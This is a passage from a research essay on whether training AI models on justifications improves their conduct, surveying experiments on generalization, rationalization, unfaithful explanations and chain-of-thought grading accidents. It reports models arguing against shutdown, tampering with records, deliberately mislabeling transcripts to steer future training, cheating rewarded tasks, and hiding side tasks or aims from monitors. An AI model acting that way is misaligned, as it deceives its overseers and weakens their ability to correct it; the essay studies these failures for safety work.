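Better data in general could also explain some of the improvement. A small experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, shows how easily such an effect can be mistaken for an effect of reasons. They trained a small model on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, and it then boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas, 10.3% of the time. When each training solution began with a sentence saying the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. But a sentence that only said the question came from a larger set of problems raised it to 62.5%, which de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain. Other filler sentences gave rates between 21.5% and 62.5%.

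The stated policy still worked best, and boxing reached 97.4% even when training covered only the text outside the boxed answers. Learning to write a reason can therefore change the decision that follows it, at least when the reason amounts to an instruction.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a decision-matched test. The researchers trained one model on advice about subjects such as food and pest control that gave explicit weight to animal suffering. They trained another on the same practical recommendations, but with ordinary practical reasons instead of concern for animals. On 200 new prompts, the first model showed more concern for animals, probably because of the reasons, since the recommendations were the same. However, the score measured how much concern a response expressed, so a model could raise it by changing its wording without changing its advice.

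De la Fuente and Conmy saw the same pattern with a trait that developers don't want. A model trained on explicit first-person reasons for staying in operation argued hardest against being shut down in new scenarios. Training on reasons seems to help a behavior spread to new situations, whether the behavior is good or bad.

A team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on similar advice and tested it on four tasks unlike the training data. In one, the model plays a therapist whose client has delusions, and in another it works as an agent under pressure to meet a target. Conduct improved on all four, though only mildly on some. This is useful support from a second company, but the team's examples were meant to show good traits in general, so they don't isolate the effect of the reasons either. The team also found that models pick up unintended patterns. Examples of asking users for clarification,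 each reasonable by itself, taught one model to ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

### Teaching the reasons first

Developers can avoid some of these problems by putting the reasons in separate documents instead of in the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on documents that discuss what its model spec requires and why. A model spec, like Claude's constitution, sets out how a model should behave. This stage, called midtraining, comes after the model has learned to predict text from its main body of data. The model then learns from example conversations that show it acting on the spec.

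The paper's clearest experiment used two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed these preferences to valuing affordable, accessible things, and the other to a preference for American culture. One copy of a model was given documents about the first spec, and another copy was given documents about the second. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations about cheese.

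The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both were trained on the same cheese conversations, so those conversations can't explain the difference. The documents don't fully explain it either, because models trained only on the documents generalized less strongly. The cheese conversations seem to have strengthened whichever value the model had already learned to associate with them.

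This is the best evidence here that reasons can determine how a model extends the same decisions to new cases. Both copies would have scored equally well on cheese, so a developer who taught the wrong reason would have had no sign of it until the model faced another subject.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on agents that could leak company data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. Their spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples were simple conversations without tools. The table shows misconduct rates as percentages.

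| Model | Before training | Examples with reasoning traces | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

The middle column is a demanding baseline because its examples already included reasoning about the spec, so the comparison is mostly between two ways of teaching reasons. The documents also add 41 million tokens of training, and some of their advantage for Qwen3-32B disappeared with more data. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 examples, training on examples with reasoning traces did about as well as the combined method, and both brought misconduct close to zero.

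One experiment compared three specs with the same five rules to separate the effect of reasons from the effect of detail. The first gave only the rules, the second added the values behind them, and the third added more specific rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misconduct, so extra detail helps even when it contains no reasons. The values had a clearer advantage against one fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fell from 20% with the plain rules to 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the values. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

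A later experiment, reported in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), found no such benefit. The researchers taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the same five rules in three ways: with no reason, with the reason its constitution assigned them, or with reasons based on American interests. The resulting models differed little in misconduct or honesty. After further training that rewarded breaking the rules, all three produced reasoning that got around the rule against harm about equally often.

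The reasons may have been too weak to help. One version's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, which gives a model little guidance about what counts as harm. Li and colleagues' explanations, by contrast, were about how good judgment goes wrong. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model in each of the three ways, so they could have missed a modest difference. Their result is still a reason not to assume that a model will follow a rule more reliably whenever a rationale is added.

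OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a broader failure. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, and another on the same number about AIs that choose the misaligned one. The documents also explain why each AI rejected the alternative. As expected, the first copy did better on multiple-choice questions close to this material. But after both copies had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, their average scores on agent tasks did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a copy trained on neither set.

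OpenAI's models never trained on demonstrations of good conduct, and Li and colleagues found that documents alone did much less than documents followed by examples. But the lack of demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, followed only by ordinary chat data. Blackmail was also one of the few tests on which OpenAI's two copies clearly differed in the expected direction, so progress on it may be a poor guide to conduct in general.

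### When the same behavior means something else

In the cheese experiment, the reasons changed what a model learned from identical examples. An earlier experiment changed the meaning of a response by changing the request. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. The models then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. This did not happen when the user asked for the same insecure code for teaching purposes.

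A model that gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user harms that user, while one that gives it to a teacher who requested it does what the teacher asked. Training seems to have taught the models about the kind of assistant that would write each response, not just about the code. This supports the idea that the purpose of an action affects how a model generalizes from it. But the purpose came from the user's request, not from a justification by the model. The two acts also differ morally, so the cases involve the same output but not quite the same decision.

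Good purposes in the training data don't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on responses that were right for their context, then tested them in contexts where the same behavior would be wrong. One set of 1,000 examples recommended keeping or sharing data in suitable cases, such as saving research data so others can reproduce the results. After training on it, the models gave bad advice about sensitive data, such as the personal data of an app's users, in 11.9% to 31.2% of cases, compared with between 0.2% and 2.4% before training. Training on another set, about choosing animals by sex for breeding, raised the rate of bad answers about equality between men and women from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%.

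Checking each training example would not have prevented this, because the examples were fine. Broad safety tests would probably have missed it too, since the models' scores on them hardly changed. Rewording the test questions reduced the problem but didn't remove it, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause. The models' internal representations of the training and test questions were similar, and training shifted both in the same direction.

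An agent trained on many examples of keeping logs could make the same mistake with a log full of customers' passwords. If it had also learned that logs are kept because investigators need them, it might see that this reason doesn't apply to the passwords. Bakman and colleagues didn't compare examples with and without reasons, so nobody knows whether reasons would have helped their models. Telling the models that appropriate behavior depends on context reduced bad privacy advice by at most 6 percentage points and sometimes made the other two problems worse. Mixing in just 50 good examples from the affected subject brought bad privacy advice back to its original level, but developers can do this only if they already know which subject is at risk.

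### Recognizing the test

Models may also behave well in a honeypot because they recognize it as a test. Training on ethical dilemmas could teach a model that an email about an engineer's affair is probably a trap, and the model might then behave well only when it suspects a trap. OpenAI raises this possibility for its own documents about AI misconduct and says future work should control for it.

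Kutasov and colleagues can rule out one version of this explanation. Sonnet 4 couldn't have read about the honeypots in its initial training, because that training ended before Anthropic published them. But it could still have found the scenarios artificial. The advice data resemble a honeypot less than the earlier examples did, which makes simple recognition less likely, but the experiments don't rule it out. Anthropic's broader assessment doesn't rule it out either, because a model can also recognize a simulated audit.

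The published honeypots are now of little use for this purpose. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that all four models it tested refused both blackmail and corporate espionage, with or without a special reasoning prompt. It attributes this to the scenarios having been public long enough for developers to train against them.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new scenarios in which current models fail. Their main examples come from runs in which the model didn't mention being tested, though it may still have suspected it. In one scenario, a company founder tries to hide a payment to himself from investors. Claude Opus 4.8 tampered with the records in 1 of 20 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in none, and GPT-5.4 in 17. These results are consistent with Claude's training carrying over to new situations, but they can't show which part of the training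 was responsible.

Another scenario is more troubling because Claude's own values seem to have caused the misconduct. Claude models had to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, so the right label was "non-compliant". But the prompt also said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse like this.

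Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of attempts. When it was told that the other label would be used to discourage such behavior, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. In some reasoning traces, the judges stated openly that the true label would train future models to do harm. Some judges gave false labels even when they had an explicit option to decline, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in up to 26.7% of attempts.

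Lynch and colleagues chose cases that engage values Claude tends to hold, so these rates don't show how often it would mislabel ordinary transcripts. The researchers also didn't compare Claude with a version trained without reasons, so something other than that training might have caused the failure. But the labels changed when the stated consequences changed, which is evidence that the traces gave Claude's actual reasons. A model can act for the sake of a good outcome, report that reason accurately and still deceive the people relying on it. Training it to reason about ethics is not enough unless it also learns to object openly or decline the task.

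### Imitating reasons and rewarding them

In the experiments that improved conduct, people or models prepared the reasons in advance, and the model learned to produce similar text. Under a justification reward, the model would write its own reasons. If the grader scored solemn language about oversight too highly, the model could learn by trial and error to use more of it in each round. A model that imitates fixed examples gets no feedback from a grader, so it can only copy what the examples contain, including their quirks.

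Anthropic's methods included some grading before training. An AI judge filtered the honeypot transcripts, and Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution. The model being trained therefore had no chance to adapt to the grader. The decision-matched pairs that improved AI judges were also fixed in advance. Google DeepMind's team also tried preference training, pairing each good response with one generated from a prompt that left out the desired trait. The results were sometimes slightly better than with imitation, but the team concluded that the method wasn't worth the extra difficulty.

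Kutasov and colleagues say they mostly used imitation because it let them test many datasets quickly. They also used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with "appropriately aligned rewards" and report similar effects, but they give no figures and don't describe a reward for the quality of reasons. Their success with imitation is therefore evidence that a model can learn better conduct from good reasons, but not that a grader could keep telling good reasons from good-sounding ones while a model was being trained on its scores. Grading reasoning traces may also teach a model to hide its reasoning.

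Reinforcement learning usually comes after a model has learned its reasons by imitation, and it might undo what the model learned. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with rewards for harmless behavior. The versions that had started with documents about the constitution and better examples stayed ahead of the others throughout. But these rewards favored the same conduct as the earlier training. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

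Khursheed and colleagues tested that situation by taking models that had learned a rule against gaming evaluations and training them on programming tasks that rewarded breaking it. The models learned to cheat on similar tasks, even when a judge continued to reward them for following the rules in conversation. On written tasks unlike the programming ones, they cheated about half as often as a model without the earlier training, so that training still had some effect.

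Later training can weaken these lessons, even when it is harmless. De la Fuente and Conmy trained two of Li and colleagues' models further on ordinary questions and answers. The model previously trained only on examples lost as much as 88% of its improvement on the misconduct tests, while the one first trained on the documents lost at most 39%. They ran this experiment only once for each model. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the benefit of documents about values disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. Training on the reasons first may make good conduct last longer, but developers would need to test for it again after each later stage of training.

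## How a reward for good reasons can teach rationalization

When a model learns from grades on its own reasons rather than by imitating good examples, a grader who reads only the text gives agents A and C the same score, so training does not favor A over C.

Suppose a model keeps the logs in every training attempt, but behaves like B in 90% of attempts, like C in 9% and like A in 1%. The grader gives A's and C's reports a score of 1 and B's a score of 0. In the simplest picture of training, each update multiplies the probabilities of A and C by the same factor, so C stays nine times as common as A. Once B has disappeared, the model behaves like C 90% of the time and like A 10% of the time. Every report then gets a score of 1, so further training doesn't change these proportions.

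On a fast disk, this model would keep the logs in 10% of attempts, up from 1%, so the reward improved its conduct a little. But before training, most of the attempts that would go wrong on a fast disk came with a report that gave the real reason. After training, 90% of attempts would still go wrong, and none of the reports would give a reviewer any warning.

In real training, the ratio of C to A could move either way. If the model writes its report after deciding, it may learn to act like C more easily, because only the report has to change. To act like A, it would have to decide on different grounds, which earns no extra reward on a slow disk. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar result, in which models trained on step scores learned to write "convincing but disconnected" steps that scored well with the reward model but had no bearing on the final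 answer.

C's route can also earn a higher reward than A's when the consideration the model hides helps it reach the decision the grader rewards.

### The math book and the pronouns

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two tasks of this kind for a small Llama model. In one, the model answered multiple-choice algebra problems. Its prompt contained a "math book" of solved problems, including the one it had to answer, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In the other, the model chose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence, such as one about a client who hears good reviews of a toolmaker's work. This prompt included an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about professions. In both tasks, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer, and a reward model scored the whole response.

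To find out which responses the reward model scored highly, the researchers had a larger model write three responses to each of 200 algebra problems. One gave the right answer and admitted using the book's solution, one gave the right answer without mentioning the book, and one gave a wrong answer. When the prompt didn't forbid using the solutions, the reward model scored both right answers highly. When the prompt forbade it, the reward model gave a lower score to the response that admitted using the solution, but still scored the one that didn't mention the book highly. This is reasonable given the information the reward model had, because someone who had solved the problem unaided might have written the same text.

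The researchers then had the Llama model write 16 responses to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This shows which responses training would reinforce, without actually training the model. They also ran both tasks without the forbidden cue, replacing the solution with an unrelated one or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". The table gives percentages of responses.

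| Responses | Math: correct | Math: admitted using the book | Pronouns: stereotyped | Pronouns: admitted using a stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response, no cue | 57.7 | 0.1 | 49.0 | 10.3 |
| Single response, with cue | 74.7 | 2.2 | 56.9 | 22.9 |
| Best of 16, no cue | 78.2 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| Best of 16, with cue | 93.3 | 1.2 | 73.1 | 32.6 |

Selection raised accuracy in the math task from 74.7% to 93.3%, while admissions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. Accuracy rose by about as much when the book didn't contain the solution, so the reward model was mostly picking better mathematics, and the rise is weaker evidence than it looks. The fall in admissions was only two or three of the 254 test problems. The stronger evidence is that having the solution still raised accuracy by 15 points after selection, although almost no response admitted using it.

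In the pronoun task, selection clearly increased reliance on the cue. Stereotyped answers rose by 16 points when the sentence named a profession, but by only 1 point when it didn't, presumably because the reward model had the same stereotypes. Admissions rose by only 10 points. With a second, smaller reward model, stereotyped answers rose to 67.3% and admissions fell slightly, to 20.8%. The admission figures are rough because the model that counted them often counted admissions that weren't there.

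Ferreira and colleagues next trained the Llama model on preference pairs, each made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses to a question. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer without admitting to using the cue, and gave a different answer once the cue was removed. Based on the majority of 16 responses, training with the larger reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 27.6% to 39.0% in the math task and from 12.7% to 26.0% in the pronoun task. With the smaller reward model, the share rose to 35.8% in the math task and hardly changed in the pronoun task. The increases were also smaller when the researchers used only the model's most likely response.

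One of their examples is close to a decision-matched pair. In a sentence about a dental assistant who explains a procedure, the untrained model chose "she", and its reason was that explaining is "typically associated with a female speaker". When the sentence said "person" instead of "dental assistant", it chose "he" as the traditional default. After preference training, the model still chose "she" for the dental assistant, but its reason was that "she" is becoming the default singular pronoun in English. The trained model's reason sounds less prejudiced, and it makes the stereotype harder for a reader to spot.

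### Giving the grader more than the text

Ferreira and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the reward model when the cue had changed the answer. For each question, they ran the model again without the cue. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response before scoring it, in which the model appeared to admit using the solutions or the stereotype. In one version, they added the sentence whenever the answer changed. In another, they added it only when the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer with the cue but not without it.

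The narrower rule worked better for selecting among 16 responses. Accuracy in the math task fell from 93.3% to 87.4%, which removed 39% of the advantage of having the solution. Stereotyped answers fell from 73.1% to 58.0%, which removed 65% of the effect of naming a profession. But the model's own admissions hardly changed, going from 1.2% to 1.5% in the math task and from 32.6% to 31.1% in the pronoun task. The added sentence penalized hidden use of the cue as much as admitted use, which removed the advantage of hiding it but added no reward for admitting it.

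Using the remedy in training also lowered the share of unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons. In the other two, both in the math task, the model's most likely responses became slightly less faithful. With the larger reward model, and going by the majority of responses, the share fell from 39.0% to about 34% in the math task, still higher than before any preference training, and from 26.0% to between 11% and 15% in the pronoun task, close to where it had started.

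A company could do the same with the log files by rerunning each agent on a fast disk and noting on its report whether the decision changed. This has an advantage over adding fast disks to the training machines when nobody knows the right decision for a fast disk, because the test only needs to detect a change in the decision.

### Outcome reward doesn't cure rationalization

A developer could remove the pressure towards C by not grading reasons at all, but models also rationalize when training rewards only their answers.

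*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) studies the sources that models cite in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model is given retrieved passages to answer from. A citation is a small justification, since it is meant to show where an answer came from. But a model can write the answer first and then attach whichever passage looks like a plausible source.

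Khan and Bhuyan gave a model a question and five passages, and had it end every sentence of its answer with one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the five passages.

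They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The original model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. None of the agents did measurably better. One, R-Search, did worse on all four sets, but only the 3-point difference on the web pages was statistically significant.

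The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had learned to search for their own. A moved citation isn't always a rationalization. The altered passage contains part of the claim, and the model was prompted to answer from the passages, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and didn't check individual cases by hand.

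Even so, one would expect this result from a reward that ignores citations. The researchers propose using their test in training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the copied words. Like the notes on the math responses, this would give the grader evidence of how the model behaves when the case is changed. But the researchers always put the copied words at the end of a passage, so a model might pass by learning to ignore stray words there, and a developer would have to vary the test.

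### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Rationalizations can also enter training as examples to imitate. Developers often have good answers but no written reasoning for them, so they show a model the question and the answer and have it write the steps that connect them. Lai and colleagues got most of their reference reasons for AI judges this way.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the answer shapes this kind of reasoning. Their most informative measure compares how uncertain a model is about each next token with and without the answer in view:

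dependence on the answer = average over tokens of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

If seeing the answer makes each next token much easier to predict throughout the reasoning, the answer is guiding the reasoning. A second measure is how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning, and a third is how much easier the reasoning makes it to predict the answer. The table shows all three measures for different instructions to the writer, on scales where reasoning written without the answer scores low and a copy of the answer scores high.

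| Instruction to the writer | Answer's words in the reasoning | Dependence on the answer | Predictability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| A stronger version of the same | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced how much of it showed in the text, but made the text depend on it more. The researchers compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear because they are trying not to. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid giving it away. The measurements don't confirm that explanation, but they show that reasoning can look less like rationalization while depending more on a conclusion fixed in advance. A grader who penalized obvious signs of rationalization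 might teach a model to reason this way.

All three measures fell when the writer first planned the steps in general terms, such as "calculate the ratio", without giving any values. The writer could still see the answer, so planning reduced its dependence on the answer but didn't remove it.

Models trained on reasoning written backwards from a known answer did badly on unfamiliar problems. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on such reasoning for 100,000 questions from a chatbot comparison site, with answers from a stronger model. Its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Part of the loss comes from the choice of questions, which had little to do with competition mathematics. Comparing kinds of reasoning is more useful because the questions and answers stayed the same. The model scored 33.3% to 35.0% with reasoning from writers told to hide the answer, 40.0% with reasoning from writers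 who planned first, and 44.2% with reasoning from a writer specially trained to plan first.

This is some of the better evidence that the quality of reasoning affects performance outside the training data when the answers are identical, but it has limits. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 33.3% and 44.2% is about three problems. The better reasoning also came with a written plan, which could help by itself. Finally, backward reasoning lowered performance only slightly on familiar material. In a separate test on ordinary chat questions, a model trained on it scored 44.0, compared with 45.2 for one trained on reasoning that a model had written without seeing an answer.

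### Why developers avoid grading reasoning traces

So far, the graded text has been text that a reader would see. A reviewer can compare that text with the model's reasoning trace, since models can acknowledge an influence in the trace and leave it out of the answer. OpenAI found that monitoring a model's trace works far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. If a grader also scores the trace, the comparison may no longer reveal what the answer leaves out.

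Strong training pressure on traces has led models to omit misconduct from them, a risk that Ferreira and colleagues also note in discussing OpenAI's work. OpenAI has therefore committed to putting no direct training pressure on the traces of its most advanced reasoning models. Korbak and Carroll restated this commitment in March 2026, when they and their colleagues reported on how well models can control what they write in their traces. The group judged that this ability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring yet, but said that direct training pressure could still make traces less informative.

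Such a commitment is hard to keep because modern training uses many separate tasks, each with its own grading code, and a mistake in any task's code can pass the trace to a grader along with the answer.

### What OpenAI's accident does and doesn't rule out

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that this had happened while it was training several of its recent models. It found the problem after building a system that automatically detects trace grading and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

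OpenAI sent a draft of its account to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026). (CoT is short for chain of thought.) OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little harm to monitorability, mainly because seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the scores graders gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that model's score, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

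The review's author mostly agrees, writing that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. These tests would have detected a large effect, but they might have missed a small effect on the grader, which can add up over a very long training run.

The author illustrates this with a rough calculation. OpenAI found that graders that saw the trace agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it but had slightly different instructions agreed with each other. Those two might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could miss a case in which the trace changed 1% of scores. If training covered ten trillion tokens, the grader scored 1.5% of them and the trace changed 1% of those scores, about 1.5 billion tokens of training would put pressure on the trace. The author thinks that could exceed the amount in almost all the research on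 how quickly such training damages monitorability. Outsiders can't check the calculation because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its training runs.

OpenAI answers with experiments in which it graded traces on purpose. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the trace properties it examined didn't change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident a trace sounds, but other properties might change faster. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one trace in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those traces. The model could stop mentioning it without changing its monitorability score, which depends on other things.

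The review's author estimates about a 3% chance that training suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying aims. Even then, the trace would probably reveal a harmful action that the model was planning. But the developer would lose early evidence of the model's bad aims, which is hard to replace because such a model may behave well until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

The conclusion also depends on trusting OpenAI. The reviewer found its account reasonable, assuming the undisclosed details were favorable, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who suspected selective reporting. OpenAI did add answers to the most important questions after seeing a draft of the review.

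### Repeated accidents at Anthropic

Anthropic reported a similar accident in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. An error had let grading code see traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, on tasks involving graphical computer interfaces, office work, and some science and mathematics. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic didn't know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

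Results were somewhat concerning on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which suggests that Mythos Preview had somewhat more control over what its trace revealed. It was also much more capable in general, so the accident may not be the cause.

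*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, another Redwood Research post, describes earlier incidents. Graders saw Claude Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic hadn't settled whether to prevent this. A separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of its training. The post argues that inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error. At a rate of 8%, the chance of finding at least one affected example is over 99.9%. The Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it. The post also praised OpenAI, prematurely as it turned out, for apparently keeping its own traces free of such pressure.

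Anthropic revised its figures in August, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It now estimated that traces had been exposed in 5.1% of the episodes used to train Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said it had believed that almost all the leaks were fixed, but then found more. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now thinks the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it saw no sign that the model's traces had become less faithful. OpenAI's reassuring result at 1.5% therefore may not hold at higher rates, or for other models and other kinds of grading.

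Hiding traces from graders may not be enough to protect the traces. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's visible output can also change its trace, and considers it plausible that this matters more than the accidents did. In the post about Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude's traces reveal less than those of OpenAI's models largely because Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering. Models can also inherit habits from their predecessors. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned the same way from still earlier ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. So a developer who scores only the final report could still end up with traces that sound more like it.

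## What better justifications do for reviewers, and to them

Even if rewarding justifications never changed a decision, better reports would still be useful because people read them. A reviewer can check a stated reason and find a mistake in it, and someone who loses out can argue against it. Whoever writes the rules can see which rule the system applied and whether it was the one they had in mind. If agent A reports that it kept the logs for the investigators, the company knows to reconsider keeping them when the investigation ends.

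In hiring, the stated reason for a rejection can matter a great deal to the applicant. Someone rejected over a missing license can send in a copy, which isn't an option when the rejection cites only poor "fit". *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen resumes, gives examples of faulty reasons. In one, the reasoning changed while the decision stayed the same, so an applicant could respond to a reason that the system no longer gave. In another, the model changed its assessment to rate the applicant as not meeting the requirements, although the evidence still indicated that they did. The audit recommends testing such systems, and perhaps training them, to give valid explanations as well as valid decisions.

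### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people subject to automated decisions have a right to a justification but not to an explanation. An explanation, in their sense, gives the reasons that actually led the system to its decision, which they think current tools are supposed to provide but can't. A justification needs only good reasons in favor of the decision, and people can look for those without examining the model's internals.

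Their main example is a queue for kidney transplants. Fifty young, healthy Black patients and fifty older white patients in poor health are waiting, and an algorithm puts all the white patients first. Tom, a Black patient in 57th place, would gain little from learning how the algorithm calculated the order. He needs a morally acceptable reason for his place, and it is hard to think of one.

Babic and colleagues give several purposes for requiring justifications. Having to give reasons makes a decision-maker say something others can challenge. Writing or reading the reasons gives people a moment to stop and think. Giving reasons for a refusal also shows some respect for the person refused. Babic and colleagues also acknowledge a less attractive purpose, which is to placate people so that they stop complaining.

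By this standard, agents A, B and C all made a justifiable decision, whatever led them to it. The standard is reasonable for judging whether the logs should have stayed on the disk that day, but it is less helpful to a company about to install a faster disk. Babic and colleagues also require a system to be reliable, but the usual evidence of reliability is a record of past decisions, and the three agents have the same record. Babic and colleagues also doubt that machines should write justifications, so their argument supports demanding good reasons more than it supports training a model to produce them.

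Other philosophers think a sufficiently accurate system needs neither. They argue that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain harms patients if it misses more diseases. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies that even someone who cares only about outcomes should usually want explanations, because people often make the final decision and may use even an accurate system badly.

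In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with help from an 86% accurate system. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. In another cited experiment, professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

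Explanations could help with both problems if they showed people when to follow the advice. Buijsman concedes that today's explanations typically don't, and would rather give AI a supporting role in which the human can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. So on the outcome-based view, the value of a better justification depends on what reviewers do with it. People have long experience of this with human decision-makers.

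### The Chenery rule

For about eighty years, US courts have applied a rule that the same decision can be lawful or unlawful depending on the reasons given for it. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery*, a dispute over the reorganization of a utility holding company. The company's managers had bought shares during the reorganization, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission based its refusal on court precedents about the duties of people who manage other people's property.

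In 1943 the Supreme Court held that the precedents didn't support the order. The Commission's lawyers also argued from its experience with reorganizations, but the Court would not consider those arguments, because a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave when it made it. The Commission then reached the same decision, this time relying on its experience and the aims of the statute, and in 1947 the Court upheld it.

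This is a decision-matched pair in which only one justification was good enough. An appeals court can normally uphold a lower court's correct result on different grounds. The Court was stricter here because Congress had entrusted the judgment to the Commission, and a court that supplied its own grounds would have been making that judgment itself. Similarly, a reviewer who approves an agent's decision after thinking of a good reason for it has made the decision alone and learned nothing about the agent. A reviewer who followed the *Chenery* rule would send B's report back, even though keeping the logs was right.

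The rule takes extra time, since it sends back some decisions that will come out the same way again. It also gives agencies a motive to write long, defensive explanations. It does nothing about agent C, because it tests only the written reasons. Courts seldom ask what actually motivated an official unless there is strong evidence of bad faith.

They found such evidence in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The government said it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that the Secretary of Commerce had wanted the question before his department looked for another agency to request it. The Supreme Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. Babic and colleagues allow a similar exception for a judge who took a bribe.

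Courts routinely check whether the stated reasons for a decision are sound, but they check whether those were the real reasons only when something else raises a doubt. A company can do better than a court because it can rerun an agent on a faster disk or read its reasoning trace, as long as the agent stays open to inspection. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability.

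### Accountability for reasons and for results

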